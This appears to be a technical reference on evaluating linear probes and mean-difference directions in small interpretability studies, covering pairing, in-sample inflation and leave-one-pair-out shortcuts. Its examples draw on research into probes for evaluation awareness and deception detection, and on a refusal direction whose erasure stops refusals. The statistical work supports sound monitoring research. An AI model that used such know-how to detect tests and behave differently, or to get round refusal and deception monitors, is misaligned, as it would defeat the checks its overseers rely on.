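# Paired and leave-one-out evaluation of linear probes and mean-difference directions in small interpretability studies

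## Probes, mean-difference directions and paired data

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, use probes and the closely related mean-difference direction to find out whether a language model's internal state differs between two conditions, such as true and false statements, or tests and ordinary use. Many of these studies use only a few dozen to a few hundred examples, while the internal state has thousands of coordinates. Separating so few examples is easy with so many coordinates, so it takes some care to tell whether a good score reflects a real difference in the model's internal state.

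### Activations and layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total at one layer and one token position. Most of the studies below use the activation at the last token of the prompt, because that is the only position where the attention steps can draw on the whole prompt. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers.

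A linear readout reduces an activation vector x to a single number, called its score. The readout is a direction w with as many coordinates as x, and the score is the inner product w·x, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. A threshold can turn the score into a yes or a no.

### Two ways to choose the direction

The first readout is the probe proper, usually fitted by logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability,

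p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c))),

and the fitting routine searches for the w and the offset c that give the correct labels the highest probability over the training examples. The probe predicts "positive" when w·x + c is above zero. Researchers normally add a penalty on large weights (an L2 penalty), whose strength they have to pick. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a typical recipe: last-token activations, each coordinate rescaled with statistics from the training split only, logistic regression with the default penalty.

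The second readout needs no search at all. Average the activations in condition a, average those in condition b, and subtract:

w = mean(a) − mean(b).

The score is again w·x, and a high score means "more like condition a". The method can overfit even though it has no penalty to tune, because all 8,192 coordinates of w are estimated from the sample and reflect its noise as well as the signal.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions on the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case in which the concept of interest lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated feature because that helps it separate the training examples, while the difference of means still points along the concept. The tilt is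 useful if new data will come from the same distribution, and one can add it to the mean difference by multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix, which gives linear discriminant analysis. That correction is hard to estimate in a small study, because a covariance matrix for 8,192 coordinates has more than 33 million distinct entries and, with only a few hundred examples, cannot be inverted without regularisation.

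A proof on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group, loosely limits how far a linear probe's direction can differ from the mean-difference direction. Under commonly used loss functions, any linear predictor that beats the best constant guess has a positive inner product with the difference of the two class means. This is a weak condition, since half of all possible directions meet it. The theorem also uses the true class means, not averages over 50 prompts.

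### Where the methods came from

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the probe for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's output without changing the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. They preferred validation loss to training loss, and warned that a probe with too many features might overfit, which would make its readings meaningless.

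Mean-difference directions became more common in research on language models in 2023 and 2024. Marks and Tegmark used them to separate true from false statements, which they called "mass-mean probing". Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, compared several readouts on models that they had fine-tuned to make systematic addition errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They fitted each readout on easy sums without "Bob" and tested it on hard sums with "Bob". The mean difference had an average AUROC (a ranking score for which 0.5 is chance, defined below) of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for discriminant analysis. They used 4,096 training examples, so the same order may not hold in a study with 100.

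Other groups used the direction to change behaviour, by adding it to the activations while the model writes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged activation differences over pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters. Earlier work had used a single pair, and they argued that using hundreds reduces the noise in the vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the mean over 128 harmless instructions from the mean over 128 harmful ones. The two sets came from separate sources and were not paired. Erasing the resulting direction largely stopped chat models from refusing. A mean-difference direction depends on the examples in the two means, however, and later work has questioned whether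 refusal has only one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, with the directions for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for refusals over a missing capability.

Researchers still routinely use both readouts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) tested ten linear readouts side by side, most of them mean-difference directions and three of them trained classifiers.

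### What pairing removes

A pair consists of two inputs that share their content and differ in the condition under study. Take the question "Which river runs through Vienna?" and put one of two lines in front of it: "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" or "You are talking to a real user:". The question stays the same and only the wrapper around it changes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs with these two framings, taken over from Hua and colleagues, to build a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is undergoing a test. (They subtracted the other way round, so in their work a high score means ordinary use. The sign is a convention, but one has to fix it before looking at the results.)

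A small model shows what the pairing buys. Write the two activations of pair i as

a_i = u_i + δ/2 + ε_i
b_i = u_i − δ/2 + ε′_i

where u_i stands for everything the two members share (topic, length, difficulty), δ for the shift that the condition produces in every pair, and the two ε terms for whatever is left over. Subtracting gives the pair difference:

d_i = a_i − b_i = δ + (ε_i − ε′_i).

Subtracting within each pair cancels the shared content u_i exactly, however large it is. Averaging over n pairs then leaves δ unchanged and shrinks the rest of the difference roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so pairing doesn't change the formula for w, and all of its benefit comes from the data.

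Without pairs, w contains an extra term: the mean content of the a group minus the mean content of the b group. If both groups are random draws from one pool of prompts, this term also shrinks with n, though it can stay large for a long time when topics differ much more than conditions do. If the groups come from different sources, it never goes away. Devbunova's experiment shows how bad this can get, for a logistic probe in her case. She trained it on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, with prompt lengths matched. She then rewrote chat requests into benchmark format, and the probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluation. It had picked up the multiple-choice layout. Once she added training data in which format no longer went along with the label, that figure fell to 7.2%. (Her "paired training" means this balancing of format and label, not pairs in the sense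 used here.)

The pair model simplifies both ε and w. ε is mostly the part of the shift that depends on the content, rather than measurement error in the usual sense, because a language model run twice on the same prompt gives the same activation apart from rounding. For example, the evaluator line may move the activation further before an exam question than before a request for a poem. Averaging over pairs therefore makes w an estimate of the mean shift for that particular mix of questions, and the mean could differ for another mix.

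Subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels what they share and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. Panickssery and colleagues write that holding the rest of the prompt constant cancels other confounding variables, which is true of the question text. But the answer letter differs within each pair, and they note that activations always separate by letter. The letter cancels in the average only if the target behaviour is assigned to "A" about as often as to "B". The evaluator and user lines have no such balancing, because one member of every pair contains the word "evaluator" and the other does not. Subtraction therefore cannot separate the model's recognition of a test from its response to that wording.

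### Scores, and the data behind them

Three metrics are common in this literature. Accuracy is the share of single examples on the correct side of a threshold. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the readout scores the correct member higher. It depends only on the sign of w·d_i, so it needs no threshold. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses a pair score of this kind, projecting the difference between two activations onto the probe direction. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the readout ranks examples backwards, as happened at several layers in the study by Heidari and colleagues.

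These numbers are not interchangeable, because the two members of a pair share content. Suppose that, for a single model and readout, the condition shifts the score along w by 2, the leftover terms have standard deviation 1, and the content has standard deviation 3, all normally distributed. Pair accuracy is then about 92%, because the content cancels. AUROC compares an a from one pair with a b from another, so the content doesn't cancel, and the value drops to about 0.67. Accuracy with the best single threshold is about 62%. This last figure applies to a monitor that must judge one conversation at a time, since it doesn't see the other member of the pair.

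A score also depends on which examples produced it. An in-sample score uses the examples that built the readout and tends to be too high. A held-out score uses examples that played no part in fitting or choosing the readout, though people often forget about the choosing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed 480 directions, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, and kept the direction for each dataset that had the best AUROC on another set of prompts. That set was then no longer held out for the chosen directions, and the paper used other data for validation. Thresholds raise the same issue. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) chooses the cut-off that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on the same prompts that supply the AUROC. The AUROC does not depend on the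 cut-off, but an accuracy computed with it on those prompts would be partly in-sample.

When there are few examples, setting some aside for testing leaves little data for fitting, so researchers usually use cross-validation. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k parts, fits the readout on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been used for scoring. With 200 pairs and k = 5, each round uses 160 pairs for fitting and 40 for scoring. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, in which each part is a single item. Every round produces a slightly different w, so the result describes the fitting procedure more than any one direction.

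Related items have to stay on the same side of a split. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), a study of how models represent the match between a search query and a document, splits its data by query, so that no query has documents on both sides. For paired prompts the unit is the pair, and leave-one-out becomes leave-one-pair-out.

### Why the samples stay small

Computing an activation takes little compute, so datasets run to thousands of rows where a template can generate labelled text, as with true and false statements about cities. Small studies mostly examine properties for which no template can generate examples, so someone has to write each matched pair and check that its two texts differ only in the property being studied.

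Some behaviours hardly ever occur. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 responses from each of six models and had another model judge whether the text showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, and one model had only about five nonzero scores in 3,000, which is too few positives to fit a probe reliably.

Labels can be hard to obtain even with a lot of effort. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, because the label is a claim about what the model believes and intends, and a model told to play a deceiver may just be following instructions. Donnelly and colleagues had the same problem with evaluation awareness. To label each prompt, they trained a model to print a special symbol whenever it recognised a test,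 using 164,470 synthetic documents and two further rounds of training. None of their ten linear readouts recovered that label reliably.

The typical dataset has far fewer examples than coordinates. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has 100 examples and 8,192 coordinates, so a probe can fit its training data perfectly even without a real signal. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) has the same number of coordinates and roughly 9 to 11 instances per class in each fold, and it cautions readers to treat its figures as a profile across layers, not as point estimates.

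Two hundred pairs would be a comfortable sample by these standards. Suppose a researcher computes the mean-difference direction from that many pairs and finds that it ranks the correct member higher in nearly all of them. Because she tested the direction on the same pairs she used to compute it, this result does not by itself show how well it would rank a new pair.

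## Why a direction scores too well on the data that built it

A score computed on the same 200 pairs means little unless the researcher knows what score she would have got if the condition had no effect on the activations. A probe would still score 100% in almost any study of this size. A mean-difference direction would score between 50% and 100%, depending on the number of pairs and how many directions the variation between pairs covers.

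### A probe can fit any labels

Take 400 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. To find a probe that fits these labels perfectly, look for a direction w with

w·x_i = y_i for i = 1, …, 400,

where y_i is the coin-toss label of activation x_i. This is a system of 400 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, and it has a solution whenever the 400 activations are linearly independent. Every example then scores exactly +1 or −1, with the correct sign. In-sample accuracy is 100%, although the labels carry no information at all.

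A perfect fit remains possible for a while even when examples outnumber coordinates. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings of N points in p dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can separate (the journal version followed in 1965):

C(N, p) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{p−1} (N−1 choose k).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take any labelling of the existing points that some hyperplane separates. If such a hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, p−1) labellings count twice, and

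C(N+1, p) = C(N, p) + C(N, p−1).

A probe with an offset has one more adjustable number, which has the same effect as one more coordinate. For the four corners of a square, this makes p = 3, and the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. The probe cannot separate the two labellings that put opposite corners in the same class.

Dividing C(N, p) by 2^N gives the share of random labellings that a probe can fit perfectly. The share is 1 up to N = p and exactly one half at N = 2p. With 4,096 dimensions, it falls steeply from about 98% at 8,000 examples to 50% at 8,192 and 1% at 8,400. According to 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, this result led to a rule of thumb in pattern recognition that the number of features should be cut to at most half the sample size before fitting a classifier. The rule is a weak safeguard, because with exactly half as many features as examples, a classifier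 can still perfectly fit half of all random labellings.

The count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any p or fewer of them are linearly independent. Activations can violate this before the first attention step. If every prompt ends in the same token, the last-token vectors are still identical at that point, and no probe can give them different labels.

Pairing does not prevent a probe's in-sample score from being inflated. Swapping the labels within pair i reverses the sign of the pair difference d_i, and perfect pair accuracy means that w·d_i is positive for every pair. In his report, Cover also states the theorem in terms of signs. Of the 2^n ways to choose signs for n vectors, exactly C(n, p) put all the vectors on one side of some hyperplane. With 200 pairs and 4,096 coordinates, every choice of signs does, so a probe can reach perfect in-sample pair accuracy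 however the labels are assigned within pairs.

Cover called a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training examples puts it in the positive class and another puts it in the negative class. When N is no larger than p, every new point is ambiguous (again assuming general position), so fitting the training labels never determines how the probe should classify a new prompt. Cover worked with random labels. He deliberately left out the fact that real classes form clusters and that training algorithms tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap, both of which help in practice. A probe with perfect in-sample accuracy may therefore be very good or useless. In an Alignment Forum post about finding directions in GPT-J-6B, a language model with 4,096 numbers per activation, Fabien tested on sentences far from the training data because a fitted direction might work on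 similar sentences and have nothing to do with the intended concept.

A strong penalty on large weights may make the probe misclassify some training examples, but its score on the training data is still inflated. As the penalty grows, w shrinks towards zero, and near zero the logistic loss falls fastest in the direction mean(a) − mean(b). A heavily penalised probe therefore approaches the mean-difference direction, which also scores too well on the data used to compute it.

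### The self-term in a mean difference

The calculation that follows is this reference's own. Let d_1, …, d_n be the pair differences, with covariance matrix S, and let m be their mean, which is the mean-difference direction. The in-sample score of pair i is m·d_i, and m contains d_i as one of its n parts. Writing this out,

m·d_i = |d_i|²/n + (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} d_j·d_i.

The self-term, |d_i|²/n, is the pair's own contribution to its score. It is a squared length divided by n, so it is never negative, and it pushes every pair towards the correct side regardless of which member the researcher labelled *a*.

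Suppose that the condition has no effect, so that the pair differences have mean zero. The self-term is then tr(S)/n on average, where tr(S), the trace, is the total variance summed over all coordinates. The other n − 1 terms are products of independent vectors. Each has mean zero and variance tr(S²), so after division by n their sum has a standard deviation of about √(tr(S²)/n). The size of the push relative to this noise is

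(tr(S)/n) / √(tr(S²)/n) = √(D/n), where D = (tr S)² / tr(S²).

D is the effective dimension. If the score is roughly normal, the in-sample pair accuracy without any signal is

Φ(√(D/n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The effective dimension D equals the number of coordinates only if the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise it is smaller, sometimes much smaller. For example, if an activation has 8,192 coordinates but one direction accounts for half of the total variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other directions, D is about 4. The inflation depends on D, not on the number of coordinates. The table gives the in-sample pair accuracy that a mean-difference direction reaches when the data contain no signal.

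| Effective dimension D | n = 50 pairs | n = 200 pairs | n = 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 4,096 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.92 |

So the researcher whose direction ranks nearly all of 200 pairs correctly would expect the same result from pure noise if D were 1,000 or more. If D were 50, she would expect about 69% from noise, and ranking nearly all the pairs correctly would be hard to explain without a real difference of some kind. Adding pairs lowers the no-signal accuracy slowly, because it depends on the square root of n. Bringing it down to 55% takes about 63 pairs for each effective dimension, or about 12,700 pairs when D is 200.

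D is easy to underestimate. The obvious method is to put the sample covariance matrix of the n pair differences into the formula, but that matrix has at most n − 1 nonzero variances, so the result can never exceed n − 1. To a good approximation the plug-in value is

D_plug-in ≈ 1 / (1/D + 1/n).

With 200 pairs, the plug-in estimate is about 100 when the true D is 200, and about 191 when the true D is 4,096. Solving for the true D corrects this bias, but the correction is unreliable when the plug-in value is close to n, because a small error in that value then changes the result greatly. Many probing recipes divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which changes S and often raises D by shrinking a few dominant coordinates. D should be computed from the same rescaled pair differences as m.

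### The same calculation with a real signal

Now let the condition shift every pair difference by the same vector δ. An in-sample score and a held-out score then have almost the same variance, about δᵀSδ + tr(S²)/n. They differ in their means:

- held-out mean: |δ|²
- in-sample mean: |δ|² + tr(S)/n.

The extra tr(S)/n comes from the self-term. (Leave-one-pair-out, the subject of the next section, removes it.)

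If |δ|² = 1 and the noise is independent with variance 1 in each of 200 dimensions, then D = 200. With n = 200 pairs, tr(S)/n and tr(S²)/n are both 1. The in-sample score has mean 2 and variance 2, so the accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. The held-out score has the same variance but mean 1, so the accuracy is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. With unlimited data, m would equal δ, tr(S²)/n would vanish, and the accuracy would be Φ(1) = 0.84.

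| Pairs n | In-sample pair accuracy | Held-out pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| unlimited | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In-sample accuracy falls as data accumulate, even though the fitted direction gets closer to δ. At n = 20 the direction is about 72 degrees away from δ, yet it ranks nearly every training pair correctly. At n = 200 the angle is 45 degrees. A researcher who watched only the in-sample accuracy might think her readout was getting worse.

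The held-out accuracy of 0.76 is also below the 0.84 that this signal allows, because noise in m lowers accuracy on new pairs. The in-sample score therefore overstates the accuracy of the fitted direction and, in this example, that of the best possible mean-difference direction too. With other covariance matrices, strong noise at right angles to δ can pull even the in-sample score below the best direction's accuracy, so the score is not a reliable upper bound.

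In the no-signal table, pure noise with D = 200 and n = 200 gives an in-sample accuracy of 0.84, the same as the true signal in this example would give with unlimited data. In-sample accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish noise from a real signal here.

Published theory supports the held-out column. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, derive the error rate of a mean-difference classifier that judges single, unpaired examples. They assume normal data, equal class sizes and a number of dimensions within a constant factor of the number of examples. Their formula has the same two variance terms. The argument of Φ for a pair is √2 times theirs, because comparing two members doubles the gap between the means but multiplies the noise by only √2. If the members of each pair in the example shared no content, their formula would give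 a single-example accuracy of Φ(0.5) = 0.69, which converts to the pair figure of 0.76. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) traces the case of equal, independent noise back to work by Raudys in 1967.

Wang and Jiang also calculate how much accuracy is lost by estimating the covariance matrix, as full linear discriminant analysis requires. When the data are normally distributed and there are fewer dimensions than examples, estimating the matrix multiplies the argument of Φ by √(1 − y), where y is the number of dimensions divided by the total number of examples. In the example, y is 200/400, and the single-example accuracy on new data drops from 0.69 to 0.64. The noise in this example is uncorrelated, so correcting for correlations has no benefit to offset the loss. When the noise is strongly correlated, the correction may improve accuracy by more than the estimation reduces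 it.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The calculation assumes independent pairs. Suppose the 200 pairs come from 40 questions, each in five wordings. Differences from the same question resemble one another, so the products d_j·d_i between its wordings no longer average to zero, and they add to the self-term. The effective number of pairs is then closer to 40 than to 200, so the inflation is larger.

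The formula also assumes that projections are close to normal. This assumption usually becomes more accurate as the variation covers more directions, but the error can be modest even in the worst case. With a single dimension and normal data, the exact in-sample accuracy for 200 pairs without signal is 0.523, compared with 0.528 from the formula. Pair differences of unequal length are a bigger problem. A pair difference ten times as long as the others has a self-term a hundred times as large, while its products with the other pairs are only ten times as large. Such a pair will almost always count as correct in-sample, and it also turns m towards itself.

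The example gives every pair the same δ. If the shift varies with content, that variation belongs in S, and the formula still works for new pairs drawn from the same mix of content.

### Plots of the fitted direction

Papers often illustrate a readout with a histogram of its training examples projected onto the fitted direction. Those examples helped to choose the direction, so the histogram exaggerates the separation between classes, just as the training score does. Readers may still find two separate humps more convincing than an accuracy figure because the plot shows the individual points.

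Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, show this with two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. They fitted a linear classifier similar to a support vector machine (a method that looks for a wide gap between classes) and projected the points onto its direction. The two samples looked very well separated. When they shuffled the labels and refitted the classifier, the new groups looked just as well separated.

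A mean-difference direction produces a similar picture. Wei and colleagues note that the gap between the projected group means equals the length of the mean difference, which is never negative. For their two samples of 50, that length would be about √(1,000 × 2/50) = 6.3, while the points within each group would have a standard deviation of about 1, so a plot would show two tight clusters with an empty strip between them. Similarly, for paired data, the average of m·d_i over the training pairs is exactly |m|², so a histogram of in-sample pair scores always has its mean on the correct side of zero.

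A flexible enough probe removes all the scatter within each group, which statisticians call data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) defines complete piling as a projection that sends each class to a single point. Such directions exist once the number of dimensions is at least one less than the number of examples, and solving the equations w·x_i = y_i from the start of this section produces one. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes conditions under which independent test data also pile up on two points as the dimension grows. Piling in the training data therefore shows only that there were enough dimensions, not that the readout is bad.

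The plot exaggerates how well the classes separate, even if it is presented only as a description. Plotting held-out examples avoids this problem. So does projecting onto principal components, the directions of greatest overall variance, provided the researcher computes them without the labels and doesn't choose which ones to show by how well they separate the classes.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

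Neuroscientists argued publicly about the same error in 2009. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use "double dipping" to mean choosing part of a dataset and then testing the choice on the same data, and they treat a classifier's weights as a gradual form of such choosing. They checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found at least one such analysis in 42% of them, though they did not conclude that all of these papers' main claims were wrong. In a demonstration, they selected brain locations using all the data before splitting it into training and test halves. The classifier identified both the type of object a volunteer was viewing and the task the volunteer was doing with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the locations using only the training half, accuracy fell to chance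 for the task and to about 75% for the type of object, which was still significantly above chance. Picking a language model's best layer using all the data inflates accuracy in the same way.

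## Leave-one-pair-out evaluation step by step

Leave-one-pair-out evaluation removes the self-term by scoring each pair with a direction built from the other n − 1 pairs. A researcher with 200 pairs fits 200 slightly different directions and tests each one on the pair left out of its fit.

### The algorithm

For each pair i from 1 to n:

1. Set aside both members, a_i and b_i.
2. From the other n − 1 pairs, recompute everything that the procedure estimates from data: the centre it subtracts from the activations, the scale by which it divides each coordinate, and the direction w_(−i).
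3. Apply that centre, scale and direction to a_i and b_i, and record both scores.
4. Count the pair as correct if a_i scores higher than b_i, and as half correct if they tie.

The pair accuracy is the final count divided by n. Removing only a_i in step 1 would leave b_i in the fitting data, which has the same content as a_i and the opposite label. The next section shows how this would distort the accuracy estimate.

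Centring doesn't affect pair accuracy, because subtracting the same vector from both members of a pair leaves d_i unchanged, but scaling does matter. Liland, Skogholt and Indahl (2022), in *A new formula for faster computation of the k-fold cross-validation*, standardised a gene-expression dataset once, before cross-validating, and warned that this introduces a small bias into the choice of penalty. Recomputing the scale in every round avoids this bias.

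### A shortcut for mean-difference directions

A mean-difference direction needs no refitting. The mean of the pair differences without pair i is

m_(−i) = (n m − d_i) / (n − 1),

and taking the inner product with d_i gives

m_(−i)·d_i = (n m·d_i − |d_i|²) / (n − 1).

The right-hand side contains only the in-sample score m·d_i and the squared length of d_i. The held-out score is positive exactly when m·d_i exceeds the pair's self-term, |d_i|²/n. Leave-one-pair-out accuracy is therefore the share of pairs whose in-sample score exceeds their self-term.

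The formula is exact if the scale is fixed in advance. If the researcher estimates the scale separately in each round, they have to run the loop, but each round needs only new means and variances.

Four pairs in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Their differences add up to (4, 4), so m = (1, 1).

| Pair | d_i | Squared length | In-sample score | Mean of the other three | Held-out score |
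|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | (2/3, 1) | 7/3 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 5 | 1 | (2/3, 5/3) | −1/3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | 10 | 2 | (5/3, 1/3) | −2/3 |

All four pairs are correct in-sample, but only pairs 1 and 3 are correct when held out. Pair 4 has the longest difference vector and had turned m towards itself. Its self-term is 10/4 = 2.5, which is more than its in-sample score of 2. The shortcut gives pair 4 the same held-out score as the refit, (4 × 2 − 10)/3 = −2/3.

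### Why the average held-out score is unbiased

The average in-sample score equals |m|², which is 2 in the example. Written as a sum over pairs, it contains n² products d_i·d_j, including the n products of a pair difference with itself. The average held-out score leaves those n out:

T = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} d_i·d_j.

When the pairs are independent and share the mean shift δ, the product of any two different pair differences has expectation δ·δ = |δ|². T averages only these products, so its expectation is also |δ|² for any n ≥ 2. The in-sample average also includes the n products of each difference with itself, which account for its extra tr(S)/n.

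T also equals |m|² minus an estimate of that excess, tr(Ŝ)/n, where Ŝ is the usual sample covariance matrix of the pair differences. In the four-pair example, tr(Ŝ) is 14/3, so T = 2 − 14/12 ≈ 0.83. T must sometimes be negative to average zero when the condition has no effect, so rounding negative values up to zero would bring back an upward bias.

Neuroimaging researchers use the same statistic to measure how far apart two patterns of brain activity are. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, compute the difference between two patterns in each scanner run, take its dot product with the average difference over all the other runs, and average the results. If each run is treated as a pair, this is the average of m_(−i)·d_i. They also rescale the data beforehand to even out the noise and remove its correlations, as in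 discriminant analysis, and divide by the number of coordinates.

Removing the bias costs some precision. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, derive the variance of both estimates for normally distributed noise. In the notation used here,

variance of |m|² = 4 δᵀSδ/n + 2 tr(S²)/n²
variance of T = 4 δᵀSδ/n + 2 tr(S²)/(n(n − 1)).

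Only the second term grows, by a factor of n/(n − 1), so it doubles with two scanner runs but rises by half a percent with 200 pairs.

The bias can also change the conclusion when several distances are compared. In one of their simulations of pure noise, with slight correlations between neighbouring conditions, a comparison based on ordinary distances favoured one of two competing models in about 77% of datasets. Unbiased distances favoured each model equally often. The same problem can arise when comparing the length of m across layers or prompt wrappers. The layer with noisier pair differences, or the wrapper with fewer pairs, will tend to show the larger "shift" even if the true shifts are equal. Comparing T avoids this, provided the layers have similar units.

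One recent refinement from that field does not carry over to matched pairs. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that the cross-validated distance equals the average squared distance between conditions minus the average squared distance within conditions, with every comparison made between different parts of the data. They reduce its variance by adding comparisons between conditions within the same part, but warn that this works only if the assignment to parts is random. In a paired dataset, the added comparisons are between each a_i and its partner b_i, which lie close together because they share content. Averaging over all n² squared distances between conditions therefore gives an estimate that falls short of |δ|² by twice the total content variance divided by n. This shortfall is larger than the original bias of tr(S)/n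 whenever the shared content varies more than the leftover terms.

### Removing a whole pair from a ridge probe

Ridge regression has a similar shortcut. A ridge probe fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares, with a penalty λ on large weights. Let X hold one activation per row, followed by a 1 for the offset. The fitted scores are then ŷ = Hy, where

H = X (XᵀX + λI₀)⁻¹ Xᵀ

is called the hat matrix, and I₀ is the identity matrix with its last entry set to zero, so that the penalty spares the offset. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, derives the residuals (label minus score) that a probe would leave on any set of examples if the fit had excluded them. For a matched pair, the calculation needs only the two in-sample residuals e_a and e_b and the 2 × 2 block of H that belongs to the pair:

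e_a(−i) = [(1 − h_bb) e_a + h_ab e_b] / Δ
e_b(−i) = [h_ab e_a + (1 − h_aa) e_b] / Δ
Δ = (1 − h_aa)(1 − h_bb) − h_ab².

The held-out scores are 1 − e_a(−i) and −1 − e_b(−i), and the pair is correct if the first is larger. The better-known formula, e/(1 − h), removes one example at a time. It does not include h_ab, the entry that links the two members, so the partner stays in the fit.

Several practical details affect the result:

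- **Centring.** If the researcher centres the data once and drops the column of ones, Liland and colleagues show that the offset still needs a correction. With 2n activations, it adds 1/(2n) to every entry of the block.
- **Size.** With 200 pairs and 4,096 coordinates, XᵀX has 4,097 rows. *Fast cross-validation for multi-penalty ridge regression* (2020) uses a standard matrix identity to replace it with a matrix of inner products between examples, which here has only 400 rows.
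- **Penalty.** λ must be positive and must stay the same in every round. Without a penalty, a probe with more coordinates than examples fits perfectly, every residual is zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.
- **Shuffled labels.** H depends on the activations alone, so a permutation test can reuse it for every shuffle.

In Treder's comparisons, the shortcut was up to 10,000 times faster than retraining, depending on the ratio of features to examples. It does not work for discriminant analysis when the size of the shrinkage penalty depends on the training data, because the penalty then changes in every round. Logistic regression has no exact shortcut either, so a logistic probe needs n separate fits.

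### What the number estimates

Researchers normally use all n pairs to fit the direction they publish or use for steering, so it is not one of the n directions fitted in the loop. Leave-one-pair-out accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the fitting procedure's average accuracy on a new pair after training on n − 1 pairs, across possible training samples.

Leaving out one pair barely changes the expected accuracy. In the example from the previous section, with 200 pairs, an effective dimension of 200 and |δ|² = 1, using 199 pairs instead of 200 lowers it by 0.03 percentage points.

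The difference between a procedure and a direction can matter more. In the same example, each m_(−i) lies about 3 degrees from m, so the 200 directions in the loop are nearly identical to the published one. Two researchers who each collected their own 200 pairs would get directions about 60 degrees apart. Agreement among the leave-one-out directions is therefore weak evidence that a second study would find the same direction. The two researchers' directions would still have similar true accuracies, because accuracy varies by only about one percentage point between samples here. An unstable probe's accuracy could vary much more, and testing one particular direction requires new pairs.

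The average score T is not subject to the loss of a training pair, because its expectation is |δ|² whatever the sample size.

### Comparison with k-fold cross-validation

Five-fold cross-validation fits each direction on 80% of the pairs, so the expected accuracy is lower than for a direction fitted on all of them. The table shows the expected pair accuracy in the running example.

| Pairs n | Direction from all n | Leave-one-pair-out | 10-fold | 5-fold |
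|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| 50 | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.666 | 0.658 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.754 | 0.748 |

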